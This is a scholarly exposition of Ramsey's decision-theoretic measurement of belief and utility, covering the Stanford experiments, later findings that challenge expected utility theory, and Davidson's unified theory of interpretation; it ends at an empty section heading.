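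Elliott argues that no proposition comes close to being ethically neutral. Let *P* be that a coin lands heads, and let *Q* be that either it lands heads and Nora receives $100,000, or it lands tails and someone kicks her in the shins. *Q* leaves the result of the toss open, but if *Q* is true, Nora gets the money on heads and the kick on tails, so she cannot be indifferent between the two outcomes. Anyone can construct a similar *Q* for the dust storm.

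The problem is smaller if we require neutrality only towards the outcomes in the gambles. The coin's result then has to make no difference to how much Nora values an afternoon by the sea, at the cinema, in the garden or at her desk. This is easy to believe, and we could check it by asking her. Elliott accepts that the restriction blocks his counterexample, but he sees no general reason to think that a suitable proposition exists for every person. The restricted requirement seems good enough for a measurement that uses a few outcomes, but it is much less satisfactory as part of a definition of belief, because it would imply that a person who cared about the result of every coin toss had no degrees of belief.

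Savage's theory, which became far more influential than Ramsey's, makes the stronger assumption that an outcome has the same value whatever the rest of the world is like. Bradley objects that hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening but sickly in summer heat. Ramsey could allow Nora's liking for hot chocolate to depend on the weather, as long as it did not depend on the coin.

### Two repairs

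Bradley finds another fault in the last stage of the construction. Ramsey assumed that for any proposition and any value, there is a world with that value in which the proposition is true, and another in which it is false. He needed this assumption to prove that degrees of belief add up like probabilities. In the train example, there must be late-train outcomes worth 1, 0.5 and every other value on the scale. Bradley says that the assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework. For example, a proposition can be so detailed that it is true in only one world. That world has only one value, so the proposition cannot be true in worlds of every value.

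Bradley's solution is to replace complete worlds with propositions, to which one can always add detail. Instead of Ramsey's assumption, he uses a principle he calls Conditionalism, which holds that for any propositions *P* and *Q*, there is some *R* such that *P* and *R* together are exactly as good as *Q*. For instance, a late train could be as good as an afternoon by the sea if Nora met an old friend on the platform. Bradley defends the principle by arguing that nothing is good or bad apart from the circumstances in which it happens. This is plausible for a late train but harder to accept for the proposition that everyone will die in agony tomorrow, since it is not clear what one could add to make that as good as an afternoon at the cinema.

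Elliott keeps the worlds but removes ethical neutrality, starting from why Ramsey needed it. A complete world includes the result of every coin toss, so if the coin lands heads in world A, nobody can offer A to Nora as the prize for tails. To swap the prizes between heads and tails, Ramsey had to use outcomes that left the result of the toss open and assume that the result made no difference to their value.

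Elliott saw that the prizes do not have to be the same, as long as they are equally good. Suppose that someone tossed a coin in a distant town long ago. Nora values an afternoon by the sea equally in a world where it landed heads and in an otherwise similar world where it landed tails, and the same is true of an afternoon of accounts. She chooses between these gambles:

- if it landed heads, the sea in a heads world; if tails, the accounts in a tails world
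- if it landed heads, the accounts in a heads world; if tails, the sea in a tails world

If she is indifferent, she believes to degree 1/2 that the coin landed heads, by the same algebra as before. The coin can still matter a great deal to her in other worlds, such as one where she has bet on it. Elliott needs only enough pairs of equally good worlds that differ over some proposition she believes to degree 1/2. He admits that for some worlds, there might be no other world she values equally, and parts of the scale could then remain undefined, but he expects this to be rare.

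Elliott proves from nine axioms of this kind, and the condition that the prizes do not affect the measured belief, that Nora's preferences fix a single set of degrees of belief and a utility scale whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. Preferences fix less in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory. But the degrees of belief in Elliott's theorem need not be probabilities, since Nora could believe more strongly that the train will be an hour late than that it will be late at all. One extra condition makes the degrees for each belief and its opposite sum to 1, and another rules out her mistake about the train, but the two together do not guarantee the addition rule. Elliott's theorem also covers only gambles with two results, whereas Ramsey's proof uses options such as the bus gamble, where Nora's prize depends on the train and then on the bus.

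Elliott counts this freedom as an advantage, because ordinary people's beliefs probably break the laws of probability, and a method that requires coherence could not measure them. This makes his theorem better than Ramsey's as an account of actual belief. But it no longer provides the argument Ramsey most wanted from the construction, that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief.

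### Choosing as if the options were real

Neither repair answers Jeffrey's objection about the experimenter with the power of the Almighty. For Nora to choose seriously between the gambles, the experimenter would have to convince her that he can make her afternoon, and perhaps the weather, depend on how a coin lands. If she believed this, she would change her mind about many other things, possibly including the train. Ramsey criticized money bets because offering one might alter the belief it was meant to measure, and his own method seems to have the same problem on a larger scale.

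Bradley replies that Nora does not have to believe in the offers. The experimenter can ask her which of two possibilities she would prefer to be true and construct the scale from her answers. Ramsey's objection to measuring beliefs by introspection does not apply, because she reports only her preferences and not her degrees of belief. But the method now relies on her understanding the question and knowing her own preferences. Bradley points out that a procedure based only on observed choices would work as well for an earthworm as for a philosopher, while his version needs a subject who can talk. This makes it less useful to a behaviourist than the original seemed to be.

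Elliott lists further idealizations that his theorem shares with Ramsey's. Nora would have to imagine complete worlds, which nobody can do, and recognize whenever two descriptions are logically equivalent. The theorem also requires infinitely many preferences, and her beliefs and desires may change while an experimenter is still collecting those preferences.

In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), Elliott separates finding out someone's beliefs from the question of what the numbers mean. A theory of measurement that addresses the second question can explain what it is for Nora to believe something to degree 0.25 even if no experimenter could ever complete the procedure. An experimenter needs a finite number of choices, and in 1956 Davidson and Suppes published a version of Ramsey's theorem that requires only finitely many outcomes.

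## What happened when the method was tried on people

In the spring of 1954, Davidson and Suppes tried a version of Ramsey's method on students at Stanford, working with the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They described the experiment in a technical report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes 1955), and again in the 1957 book *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach*.

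They wanted to improve on an earlier experiment at Harvard by Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student. The Harvard subjects bet on poker dice and knew the odds, and Mosteller and Nogee assumed that each subject's degree of belief in winning matched those odds. But degrees of belief are half of what Ramsey's method is meant to discover. Nearly all the choices were also between gambling and not gambling, so a subject who enjoyed gambling would have seemed to value money differently from one who didn't.

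### An even chance and six sums of money

The nineteen Stanford subjects were male students who had signed up for dull work, such as stapling, at $1 an hour. When the students arrived, the experimenters offered them the chance to gamble with two hours' wages instead, and only one turned it down.

The first task was to find something that the subjects believed to degree 1/2. A coin did not work because most subjects preferred one side, and they had similar preferences between odd and even numbers on a die. Davidson and colleagues instead used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. A subject might win 5¢ by betting correctly on ZOJ or 6¢ by betting correctly on ZEJ, and lose 5¢ if he was wrong. If he thought the syllables equally likely, he would bet on ZEJ, and he would switch to ZOJ when the extra cent moved there. All nineteen subjects did this.

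The experimenters then gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of 1, and looked for other sums at equal steps on the same scale. They first found a loss, *c*, such that an even gamble between *c* and winning 6¢ was as good as losing 4¢ for certain. The utilities of *c* and winning 6¢ must average −1, so *c* has a utility of −3. They next found a win, *d*, such that an even gamble between *d* and *c* was as good as one between winning 6¢ and losing 4¢. The latter gamble has an expected utility of 0, so *d* has a utility of 3. Two more sums, at −5 and 5, completed the scale.

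Subjects always had to choose one option, so the experimenters could not observe indifference. They looked instead for the point where a subject changed his choice. In their example, he chooses between a gamble that wins 12¢ or loses a sum larger than 11¢ and a gamble that wins 6¢ or loses 11¢. He takes the first gamble when its loss is 16¢ or 17¢ and the second when that loss is 18¢ or 20¢, so the two must be equally good to him at a loss between 17¢ and 18¢. Each new sum depended on the sums before it, so the uncertainty grew. For one subject, the experimenters could say only that the win with a utility of 5 lay between 10¢ and 23¢.

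The experimenters still had to test whether these numbers measured anything. If the sums are equally spaced in utility, an even gamble between winning 6¢ and suffering the loss at −5 should be as good as one between losing 4¢ and losing *c*, because the utilities add up to −4 in both cases. The experimenters made four checks of this kind, and fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed them all. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

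Twelve of the fifteen people had utilities that did not rise in proportion to money, so they were not simply maximizing their average winnings. One of them could choose between a gamble that won 6¢ or 11¢ and a gamble that lost 4¢ or won a larger sum. The second pays more on average only if the larger sum is above 21¢, but he already took it at 18¢, as his utilities predicted.

This was a success for Ramsey's method, but the checks were fairly easy to pass, partly because the bounds were wide. For about a third of the subjects, the experimenters also had to adjust *c* by a cent or two first, because they suspected that a liking or dislike for gambling had distorted the comparison with a sure loss. They left out five further checks that involved sure gains or losses, where such a distortion would have appeared.

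### Measuring a belief, and measuring people twice

Once Davidson and colleagues had a scale of utility, they used it to measure how strongly seven of the subjects believed that a different die would land on a particular side. This die had two rounded ends, so it could land on only four sides, each with its own syllable. They used three sets of prizes for each person.

For five subjects, the three results were compatible, as Ramsey's definition requires, and four of these five had a degree of belief in the side below its objective probability of 1/4. The other two subjects' results were incompatible. One had a degree of belief of at least 0.41 with one set of prizes and at most 0.35 with another. The experimenters did not require degrees of belief to obey the addition rule for probabilities, partly because some evidence suggested that people break it. They saw the results mainly as an illustration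 of the method.

They also measured the utilities of eight subjects again after a few days or weeks, and those of two a third time. Three subjects gave exactly the same answers the second time. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the new range for a sum of money overlapped the old one, and four of the six exceptions came from a foreign student who had some difficulty with the language.

The laboratory conditions helped produce this stability. Pilot studies had shown that a run of wins or losses changed what people chose, so the experimenters delayed most payments and rotated three dice with different syllables. In *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati argues that they took psychological influences into account mostly to neutralize them, so that their subjects would behave as the theory required. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization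 in Psychology*, describes Davidson's early assumptions of rationality as practical devices for handling problems of method, rather than as necessary conditions for interpreting anyone. The Stanford group could learn something about utility by removing the effects of luck, just as an experimenter can learn something about gravity by removing air resistance. But their results do not show how closely people follow the theory when those effects remain.

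The method was harder to apply when the prizes were not money. Early in 1955, Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students gambles for records of classical music. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) aimed to use the measured utilities to predict further choices. But according to Moscati, many of the students' choices were intransitive, probably because the records seemed too similar, and this made it hard even to rank the records for each student.

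### Why Davidson lost confidence in the experiments

Davidson came to doubt that such experiments measured something stable. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), he and the economist Jacob Marschak observed that people do not always make the same choice between the same options, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Their theory therefore dealt with the probability that a person would choose one option over another. On this approach, someone who chooses tea over coffee on seven days out of ten prefers tea, and choosing coffee on the other three days does not contradict that preference.

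In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson described a further experiment, in which people chose between every possible pair from a small set of options, then did so again in later sessions. The options were too complicated for the subjects to remember their earlier answers, and the subjects were not paid until the end, so they could not learn from results. Even so, their choices became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions almost no intransitivity remained.

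This was a problem for the theory, which describes a person's preferences at one moment but not how choosing might change them. But when Davidson treated the option a person chose most often across all the sessions as her real preference, almost all the inconsistencies disappeared. The subjects seemed to have had consistent values from the start and become better at choosing in line with them. Davidson could not find a formal theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

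The wording of the bets was another problem. The psychologist Ward Edwards had described the same bets in different ways, for example by stating the loss before the gain, to see whether people would choose differently. In an essay on Davidson's decision theory in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), Pol-Vincent Harnay and Pétronille Rème trace Davidson's later work on interpretation partly to this effect of wording on choice. Complex gambles have to be described in words, and if a subject chooses differently when the same gamble is described in two ways, she may be inconsistent, or she may have understood the descriptions as different offers. An experimenter can't tell which from her choices without assuming what the words mean to her, and Davidson concluded that decision theory needed a theory of meaning.

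In 1976 Davidson wrote that once he and his colleagues had given preference a clear behavioural meaning, decision theory became "eminently testable, and palpably false". But he also asked how they could have known that the experiment wasn't changing their subjects' preferences. The 1955 report had already acknowledged this difficulty. The theory is about preferences, and choices are evidence for preferences only if the preferences stay the same throughout the test. An experimenter who finds inconsistent choices can therefore reject the theory, or conclude that the subject changed her mind or misunderstood the question.

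### Reversals, urns and certain gains

Later researchers found departures from the theory that are harder to attribute to confusion or a change of mind, because many people depart from it in the same direction. One is preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Several experiments used this pair:

- a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1
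- a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but ask more money for the long shot. In an experiment that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, 127 of 173 subjects priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

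Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If these prices show what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. Either her preferences are intransitive or they depend on how the experimenter asks about them. The second possibility is worse for Ramsey's definition, because choosing and pricing would then give different utilities for the same person, with no obvious reason to call one set correct.

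Preference reversal makes it hard to say what a person values. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who had reviewed the Stanford book, raised a similar problem for belief. In one of his examples, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize, and they would also rather bet against red than against black.

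On Ramsey's definition, the first choice shows that they believe more strongly in red than in black, and the second shows that they believe more strongly in not-red than in not-black. If degrees of belief in a proposition and its opposite add up to 1, the second choice implies that they believe less strongly in red than in black, which contradicts the first. The Stanford group's weaker theory faces the same contradiction because, although it drops the general addition rule, it still requires opposites to add up to 1. Ellsberg reported that some people kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as a slip. A natural explanation is that they dislike betting on either side when they don't know the odds. If so, their choices reflect something besides how strongly they believe in each colour and how much they want the prize.

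The third departure involves sure gains. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second, and this should not change the preference of anyone who maximizes expected utility. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the original results held up, though some were weaker.

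This evidence is extensive, but it counts against Ramsey's theory only if we assume that people's degrees of belief match the probabilities they read. The Stanford group had criticized Mosteller and Nogee for assuming this. The assumption is plausible if the chances come from, say, twenty tickets that the subject considers equally likely. Ellsberg's urn makes a stronger case against the theory because the contradiction follows no matter what proportion of black and yellow balls the subject expects.

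### Whether people refute the theory

The theory is false of people if it is taken to claim that everyone's choices maximize expected utility for fixed degrees of belief and utilities. People's choices often depart from this pattern, in directions that psychologists can predict.

Davidson drew a different conclusion about basic consistency. In "Mental Events" (1970), he compared the transitivity of preference with that of length. If a surveyor reported that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would doubt his measurements before we doubted that length is transitive. In the same way, an interpreter who finds a circle in someone's preferences has reason to recheck what she took the person to want or mean. She can accept some inconsistency, since people make mistakes, but she can recognize a mistake only against a background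 of choices that make sense. Davidson argued similarly about language. As the introduction to the Argumenta issue explains, he thought that if we completely failed to translate someone's speech, we would have no reason to suppose they had beliefs.

Davidson had a reply to the objection that this protects the theory from any possible evidence. He said that an explanation's empirical content comes mainly from the particular beliefs and desires it attributes to someone, rather than from the assumption that she is rational. A neighbour who says that the woman with the umbrella expects rain will have to reconsider if she then hangs her washing outside. Suppes, in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, objects that Davidson separates psychology from physics too sharply. He cites a historian's view that experiments had little influence on the development of rational mechanics, the mathematical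 theory of motion. If he is right, psychology is not the only science with a framework that single experiments cannot overturn.

One way to test between the two conclusions is to have people make the same choices again. If someone's preferences really run in a circle, she should choose in the same circle the second time, whereas random mistakes should usually produce a different pattern. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (2008) tested this way for circles that two rival theories of choice predict. It estimated the rate of error from how often people answered the same question differently. Very few people repeated a circular pattern. The same was true when hundreds of people faced gambles that Tversky had used to produce such patterns.

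Preferences also seem to drift. When 22 people answered the same questions over a series of sessions, 21 of them changed their answers more often between distant sessions than between neighbouring ones. Random mistakes alone would not produce this pattern, since they should cause as many changes between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones. So Davidson's tolerance looks justified on transitivity, and much of the apparent irrationality comes from error or from people changing their minds.

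Repetition does not explain away Ellsberg's result in the same way, at least for people who keep to their choices after seeing the conflict. But we can still make sense of these people by crediting them with ordinary beliefs and desires. They want the prize, they know that 30 balls are red, and they would rather not depend on a number nobody has told them. Ramsey's definition, however, gives no consistent number for how strongly they believe that the ball is black. Their choices therefore show that expected utility theory does not describe people exactly, but they are not the wholesale breakdown that Davidson had in mind.

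Evidence against Davidson's own claim would have to be more extreme. We would need to find someone whose choices fitted no sensible combination of beliefs and desires, but who we had good reason to think had beliefs anyway, perhaps because of recordings from her brain. Davidson would reply that nothing in those recordings could count as a belief unless it helped to make sense of what she did. He never specified how much inconsistency would be too much, so his claim is harder to test than the theory he tested at Stanford.

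## How Davidson extends the method to language

Davidson's experiments had convinced him that decision theory needed a theory of meaning. When an experimenter offers someone "£10 if it rains, nothing if it doesn't", she must mean the same by "rains" as the experimenter does for her response to show how strongly she believes that it will rain.

The experimenter can't settle this by learning the subject's language first. Suppose a man points at a whale and calls it a fish. He may believe that whales are fish, or he may use "fish" for anything that lives in the sea. Meaning is therefore a third unknown alongside belief and desire. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson proposed a way to find all three from evidence that can be gathered without already knowing any of them.

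### Separating meaning from belief

Davidson had started with a smaller problem, how to separate meaning from belief. He took it from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by observing which sentences its speakers accept or reject in different circumstances. Quine tied the meaning of simple sentences to patterns of stimulation at a speaker's nerve endings, while Davidson tied it to the objects and events that the speaker and the interpreter can both see.

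Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true, meaning those he believes to be true. She can know that he holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. Suppose she knows no Italian and notices that a speaker, Ivo, holds "piove" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. He does so partly because of what "piove" means to him and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither.

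The principle of charity lets her assume what Ivo believes and use that to work out what his words mean, as Kirk Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson*. If Ivo is mostly right about his surroundings, he probably believes that it is raining when it is, so "piove", as he uses it, is probably true if and only if it is raining. This is only a first guess. If he says "piove" under a lawn sprinkler, she can conclude that he made a mistake or that the word covers any falling water, whichever fits better with what else he says and does. Davidson gave only rough rules for where to assume that Ivo agrees with her. Agreement usually matters more about general laws than about single cases, and more about what is in plain view than about what is hidden.

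Ivo can produce endlessly many sentences, so the interpreter needs a finite set of rules that covers them all. Davidson borrowed the form of these rules from the logician Alfred Tarski. For a small part of Italian, one rule might be that "Maria" refers to Maria. Another might be that a name followed by "dorme" makes a sentence that is true if and only if the person named is asleep. A third might be that joining two sentences with "e" makes a sentence that is true if and only if both are true. Together with the interpreter's guess about "piove", these rules imply that "Maria dorme e piove" is true if and only if Maria is asleep and it is raining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski had explained truth in terms of translation, whereas Davidson used truth to explain meaning.

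Knowing when a sentence is true may not be enough to know what it means. "La neve è bianca" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green, but nobody could learn from this what the Italian sentence means. Davidson answered that the same rules must also work when Ivo points at things and calls them snow, grass, white or green, so a theory that confused snow with grass would soon give wrong results.

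In 1976 the philosophers John Foster and Brian Loar showed that a bad theory can pass this test. For example, someone could propose that a name followed by "dorme" is true if and only if the person named is asleep and 2 + 2 = 4. This rule gives the right result whenever anyone uses the word, although "dorme" has nothing to do with arithmetic. Ludwig concludes that a theory can correctly predict when each of a speaker's possible utterances would be true and still fail to give their meanings. He also doubts that choosing the simplest such theory would guarantee the right one.

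Quine raised a further problem. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so a speaker's use of a word in the presence of rabbits fits either meaning. Davidson thought the remaining choice between interpretations was harmless, like the choice between grams and ounces. Ludwig considers it a serious difficulty, because the interpreter herself distinguishes rabbits from rabbit parts but cannot tell from her evidence which the speaker is talking about.

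### Why Davidson needed more than sentences held true

Charity works best for sentences like "piove", which Ivo accepts or rejects according to what he can see. It helps the interpreter less with sentences about viruses or inflation, for which she needs to know what Ivo counts as evidence. In one of Davidson's examples, she has tentatively taken one sentence to mean that there is a patter on the roof and another to mean that it is raining. If she is right, Ivo should become more confident of the second when he becomes confident of the first.

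To observe such changes, she needs to measure degrees of belief, which Ramsey had derived from preferences. She also needs to know something about Ivo's desires before she can tell whether he holds a sentence true, since he might say "piove" as a joke or to keep her indoors. So the theory of meaning needs decision theory too, and neither can be worked out before the other.

This is why Davidson came to rely on preferring true, which depends on all three unknowns. Whether Ivo prefers "piove" true rather than "nevica" depends on what he takes the sentences to mean, how much he values the situations they describe, and what he thinks is likely to happen if they are true.

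Davidson thought that the interpreter could detect this preference before knowing any of these things, but he did not explain how. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find this puzzling, because a person might pick one sentence over another because he believes it or because he wants it to be true. In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson answered that an interpreter who used the wrong test would get results that made no sense and would have to try another. This lets her recognize a failed test but gives her no guidance on which to try first.

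### Jeffrey's theory without gambles

Ramsey's theory does not suit this kind of evidence. The interpreter cannot tell that a sentence offers Ivo a gamble until she understands much of his language, including how he expresses the connection between a coin's landing heads and his winning a horse. Davidson instead used the theory in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey assigned both credences and utilities to propositions, and ranked propositions by how good it would be if they were true. He called the utility of a proposition its desirability.

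The theory depends on an averaging rule. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, and the person gives some credence to at least one of them, then

des(*X* or *Y*) = [P(*X*) × des(*X*) + P(*Y*) × des(*Y*)] / [P(*X*) + P(*Y*)]

Here P is the person's credence and des is desirability. By this rule, the desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is the average of the desirabilities of *X* and *Y*, weighted by their probabilities.

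Risk enters the theory because most sentences can come true in better and worse ways. Davidson's example is "The agent bets one dollar", said of an agent who will win if the next card is a club. Suppose the agent's credence in a club is 1/4, and he values betting and getting a club at 4, and betting and not getting one at −1. The sentence is then worth 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × (−1), or 0.25, to him. This works much like a Ramsey gamble, but the card does not have to be ethically neutral. If the agent likes clubs, the value of 4 already includes this.

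A tautology is a sentence that logic alone makes true, such as "It is raining or it is not raining". Nobody has any reason to be glad or sorry that it is true, so Jeffrey set its desirability at 0. "*X* or not-*X*" is a tautology, and the credences in *X* and not-*X* add up to 1, so the averaging rule gives

P(*X*) × des(*X*) + P(not-*X*) × des(not-*X*) = 0

As long as des(*X*) is not 0, we can rearrange this as

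P(*X*) / P(not-*X*) = −des(not-*X*) / des(*X*)

Suppose Ivo puts the desirability of sun tomorrow at 2 and of no sun at −6. The ratio of his credence in sun to his credence in no sun is then 6/2, or 3 to 1, so he believes to degree 0.75 that it will be sunny. Someone who already expects sun has little to gain if it is sunny and more to lose if it isn't. The formula gives no answer for sentences Ivo doesn't care about, since both desirabilities are 0. The interpreter can find his credence in such a sentence only by combining it with sentences he does care about.

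The interpreter starts with only a ranking, without numbers, but even a ranking contains information about credences. Suppose that Ivo would be equally pleased by sun tomorrow and by a letter from his sister, and prefers both to a tautology, but would mind the absence of sun more than the absence of a letter. It follows that he thinks the letter is less likely than the sun.

With enough comparisons of this kind, she can construct a scale. Once she finds two equally likely sentences that cannot both be true, she can use them as Ramsey used the coin, because the averaging rule puts "one or the other" exactly halfway between them in desirability. Jeffrey's theory fixes the resulting numbers less tightly than Ramsey's does, but Davidson accepted this.

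### Finding the word for "not both"

Jeffrey's propositions are the meanings of sentences, so using his theory unchanged would again assume that the interpreter understands Ivo. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences she has not yet interpreted. She can still apply Jeffrey's formulas, because she only needs to know how sentences are built from simpler ones with words such as "not", "and" and "or", not what the simpler sentences mean.

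She can find these words because a tautology's desirability is a weighted average of the desirabilities of any sentence and its negation. A rational person therefore cannot prefer both "It will be sunny" and "It will not be sunny" to a tautology, or prefer a tautology to both.

Davidson's interpreter looks first for a connective that means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. All the other connectives that she needs can be defined from it. For instance, "not both *S* and *S*" is equivalent to "not *S*". Suppose that a speaker's language has a word "nuk" that joins two sentences, and she guesses that it means "not both". If she is right, then:

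- "*S* nuk *S*" means that *S* is false
- "*R* nuk (*R* nuk *R*)" means that *R* and its negation are not both true, which is a tautology

She can now test the guess on the speaker's preferences. The guess fails if, for any *S* and *R* she tries, he prefers both *S* and "*S* nuk *S*" to "*R* nuk (*R* nuk *R*)", or prefers "*R* nuk (*R* nuk *R*)" to both of them. If "nuk" meant "and", "*S* nuk *S*" would be equivalent to *S*, and "*R* nuk (*R* nuk *R*)" would be equivalent to *R*, so the guess would fail as soon as he preferred any sentence to any other. Once she has identified "nuk", she can look for a word that always turns *S* into a sentence he ranks level with "*S* nuk *S*", and take that word to mean "not".

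Davidson needed three attempts to find this test. In *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Rabinowicz describes them and the help Davidson received from the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger. In a 1978 lecture, Davidson had the interpreter look for "neither … nor", on the principle that anyone who prefers *p* to *q* also prefers not-*q* to not-*p*.

This principle does not always hold. Ivo may prefer a large legacy to sun tomorrow but mind getting no legacy less than getting no sun, because he never expected a legacy. The test also could not distinguish "neither … nor" from "not both", since "neither *S* nor *S*" and "not both *S* and *S*" are both equivalent to "not *S*".

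In Oslo in 1979, Davidson proposed to start with "either *p* or *q*, but not both". He assumed that such a sentence always lies between *p* and *q* in the speaker's ranking. Kanger showed him that it does not, and Rabinowicz gives a simple example, which we can put in terms of money. An envelope is equally likely to contain nothing, £2 or £3, and the holder values these at 0, 2 and 3. "It contains nothing or £2" is worth 1 to him, and "It contains nothing or £3" is worth 1.5. If exactly one of these sentences is true, the envelope must contain £2 or £3, so "either *p* or *q*, but not both" is worth 2.5, more than either sentence.

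In 1980, Kanger published a paradox based on the faulty assumption. He also suggested refinements to the "not both" test, which Davidson presented in Uppsala that spring. Davidson uses this test in the version of the unified theory in *Problems of Rationality*, where he thanks Kanger for his help.

Rabinowicz found that the test still had gaps. "Neither … nor" can pass it, because "neither *R* nor (neither *R* nor *R*)" is a contradiction. Contradictions have no desirability in Jeffrey's theory, so the speaker never prefers a contradiction to anything, or anything to a contradiction, and there are no preferences to check. Rabinowicz repairs this by requiring that the supposed tautology have a place in the speaker's ranking.

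He also points out that "nuk" might mean "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both". The interpreter could exclude these meanings if she also knew which sentences the speaker held true, but Davidson wanted to use only preferences.

Rabinowicz also raises a worry about circularity. The test assumes that the speaker's preferences obey Jeffrey's rules, but the interpreter can't check this until she knows which words are the connectives. He thinks she can deal with this by trial and error. She supposes that "nuk" means "not both", works out the consequences, and tries another word if the preferences don't fit the theory. This is a good answer, and it fits Davidson's view that interpreters test all their assumptions together, but it means that the test suggests a hypothesis about the first connective without proving it.

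### From credences to meanings

The interpreter now has credences and desirabilities for all of Ivo's sentences, but she cannot yet translate any complete sentence. She can now apply charity to the credences, which contain more information than a list of sentences held true would.

She can find more of the language's logical structure by looking at how Ivo's credences in different sentences are related. For example, if he gives high credence to one sentence of the form "*a* = *b*" and another of the form "*Fa*", whatever "*F*" means, he should also give high credence to "*Fb*". This pattern helps her find the sign for identity. She can find words such as "all" and "some" in a similar way, and so learn how his sentences divide into names and predicates.

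For sentences about the speaker's surroundings, the interpreter looks at what makes his credence in them rise and fall. In Davidson's example, a speaker regularly gives high credence to "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready and low credence when it is not. The interpreter then tries a theory on which the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready.

She interprets the more theoretical sentences last, using conditional credences, which show how strongly Ivo would believe one sentence if another were true, and therefore what he treats as evidence for what. Once she knows what the sentences mean, she can work out what Ivo believes and wants from the credences and desirabilities he gives them.

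### What the theory does not reduce

The unified theory does not reduce the mind to behaviour, because it starts from a mental attitude, that of preferring one sentence true rather than another. Davidson called this attitude "a pretty complicated one". He thought Ramsey's theory also starts from a mental notion, a ranking of options, and uses it to give content to two others, credence and differences in utility. The unified theory lets one derive meaning as well.

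Davidson gained a starting point that does not require the interpreter to know the content of any attitude. To report a belief correctly, we must describe its content in the right way, because someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is bright, even though both are the planet Venus. Preferring one sentence true to another is a relation between a person and two sentences, and it holds however we describe the person or the sentences. If Ivo prefers the first sentence on a page true to the second, we can report this by pointing at the page. Philosophers call such a relation extensional.

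Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe an ideal interpreter who starts with physical facts alone and so cannot take preferences among sentences as given. This interpreter would first have to work out from the movements of Ivo's body that he prefers one sentence to be true rather than another. Davidson's theory does not provide this step, because he thought the theory's basic concepts could not be defined in physical terms.

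### The official and the unofficial story

In a later essay, *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson called the route from preferences to connectives, credences and meanings the "official story". He described it as an informal proof that the preferences would be sufficient evidence for the rest, and compared it with Ramsey's demonstration that simple preferences are enough to fix beliefs and values.

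Davidson admitted unofficially that nobody interprets people this way. We never have enough evidence about which sentences someone prefers true, but we always have a great deal of other evidence. We assume a lot about what the people we meet want, mean and believe, and we have to interpret them in earnest mainly when one of these assumptions fails. Davidson wanted to know what makes thought and language interpretable at all.

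Davidson used this distinction to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had objected that radical interpretation gives a false account of how linguists study new languages and how children learn their first language. He replied that he had never meant it as an account of either.

They also objected that his interpreter ignores most of the available evidence, including Chomsky's discoveries about how much grammar seems to be innate. Davidson answered that he set no limits on what evidence might be relevant to language. He was asking only whether a small and simple body of evidence would be enough. He added that children still have to learn what the words of English or Hebrew mean from what other people do, however much grammar they are born with.

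The sharpest disagreement was about what goes on inside an interpreter. Davidson had written that if a theory correctly describes what an interpreter can do, it adds nothing to say that some mechanism in her must correspond to the theory. Chomsky called this "utterly wrong-headed" from the standpoint of the natural sciences, because he took Davidson to be denying that the mechanism is of interest. Davidson said that he had meant only a tautology. If a pill puts people to sleep, we learn nothing more by hearing that something in it has the power to do so, although it would be very interesting to know what that something is.

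Davidson still maintained that the mechanism would not answer his question. Even if we were all born speaking English or Polish, he wrote, we could still ask how we understand others and what gives our sentences their content. This is a fair defence against the charge that he had offered a bad theory of language learning. But the two inquiries may still be connected, because a discovery about how people understand speech could reveal a constraint on meaning that his interpreter lacks. The "dorme" and rabbit examples suggest that the interpreter may need more constraints than Davidson provided.

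Davidson acknowledged other limits. The formal theory describes perfect logicians, so it cannot account for irrationality. It also describes a person at a single moment and does not explain how he should take in new information.

### Too few sentences

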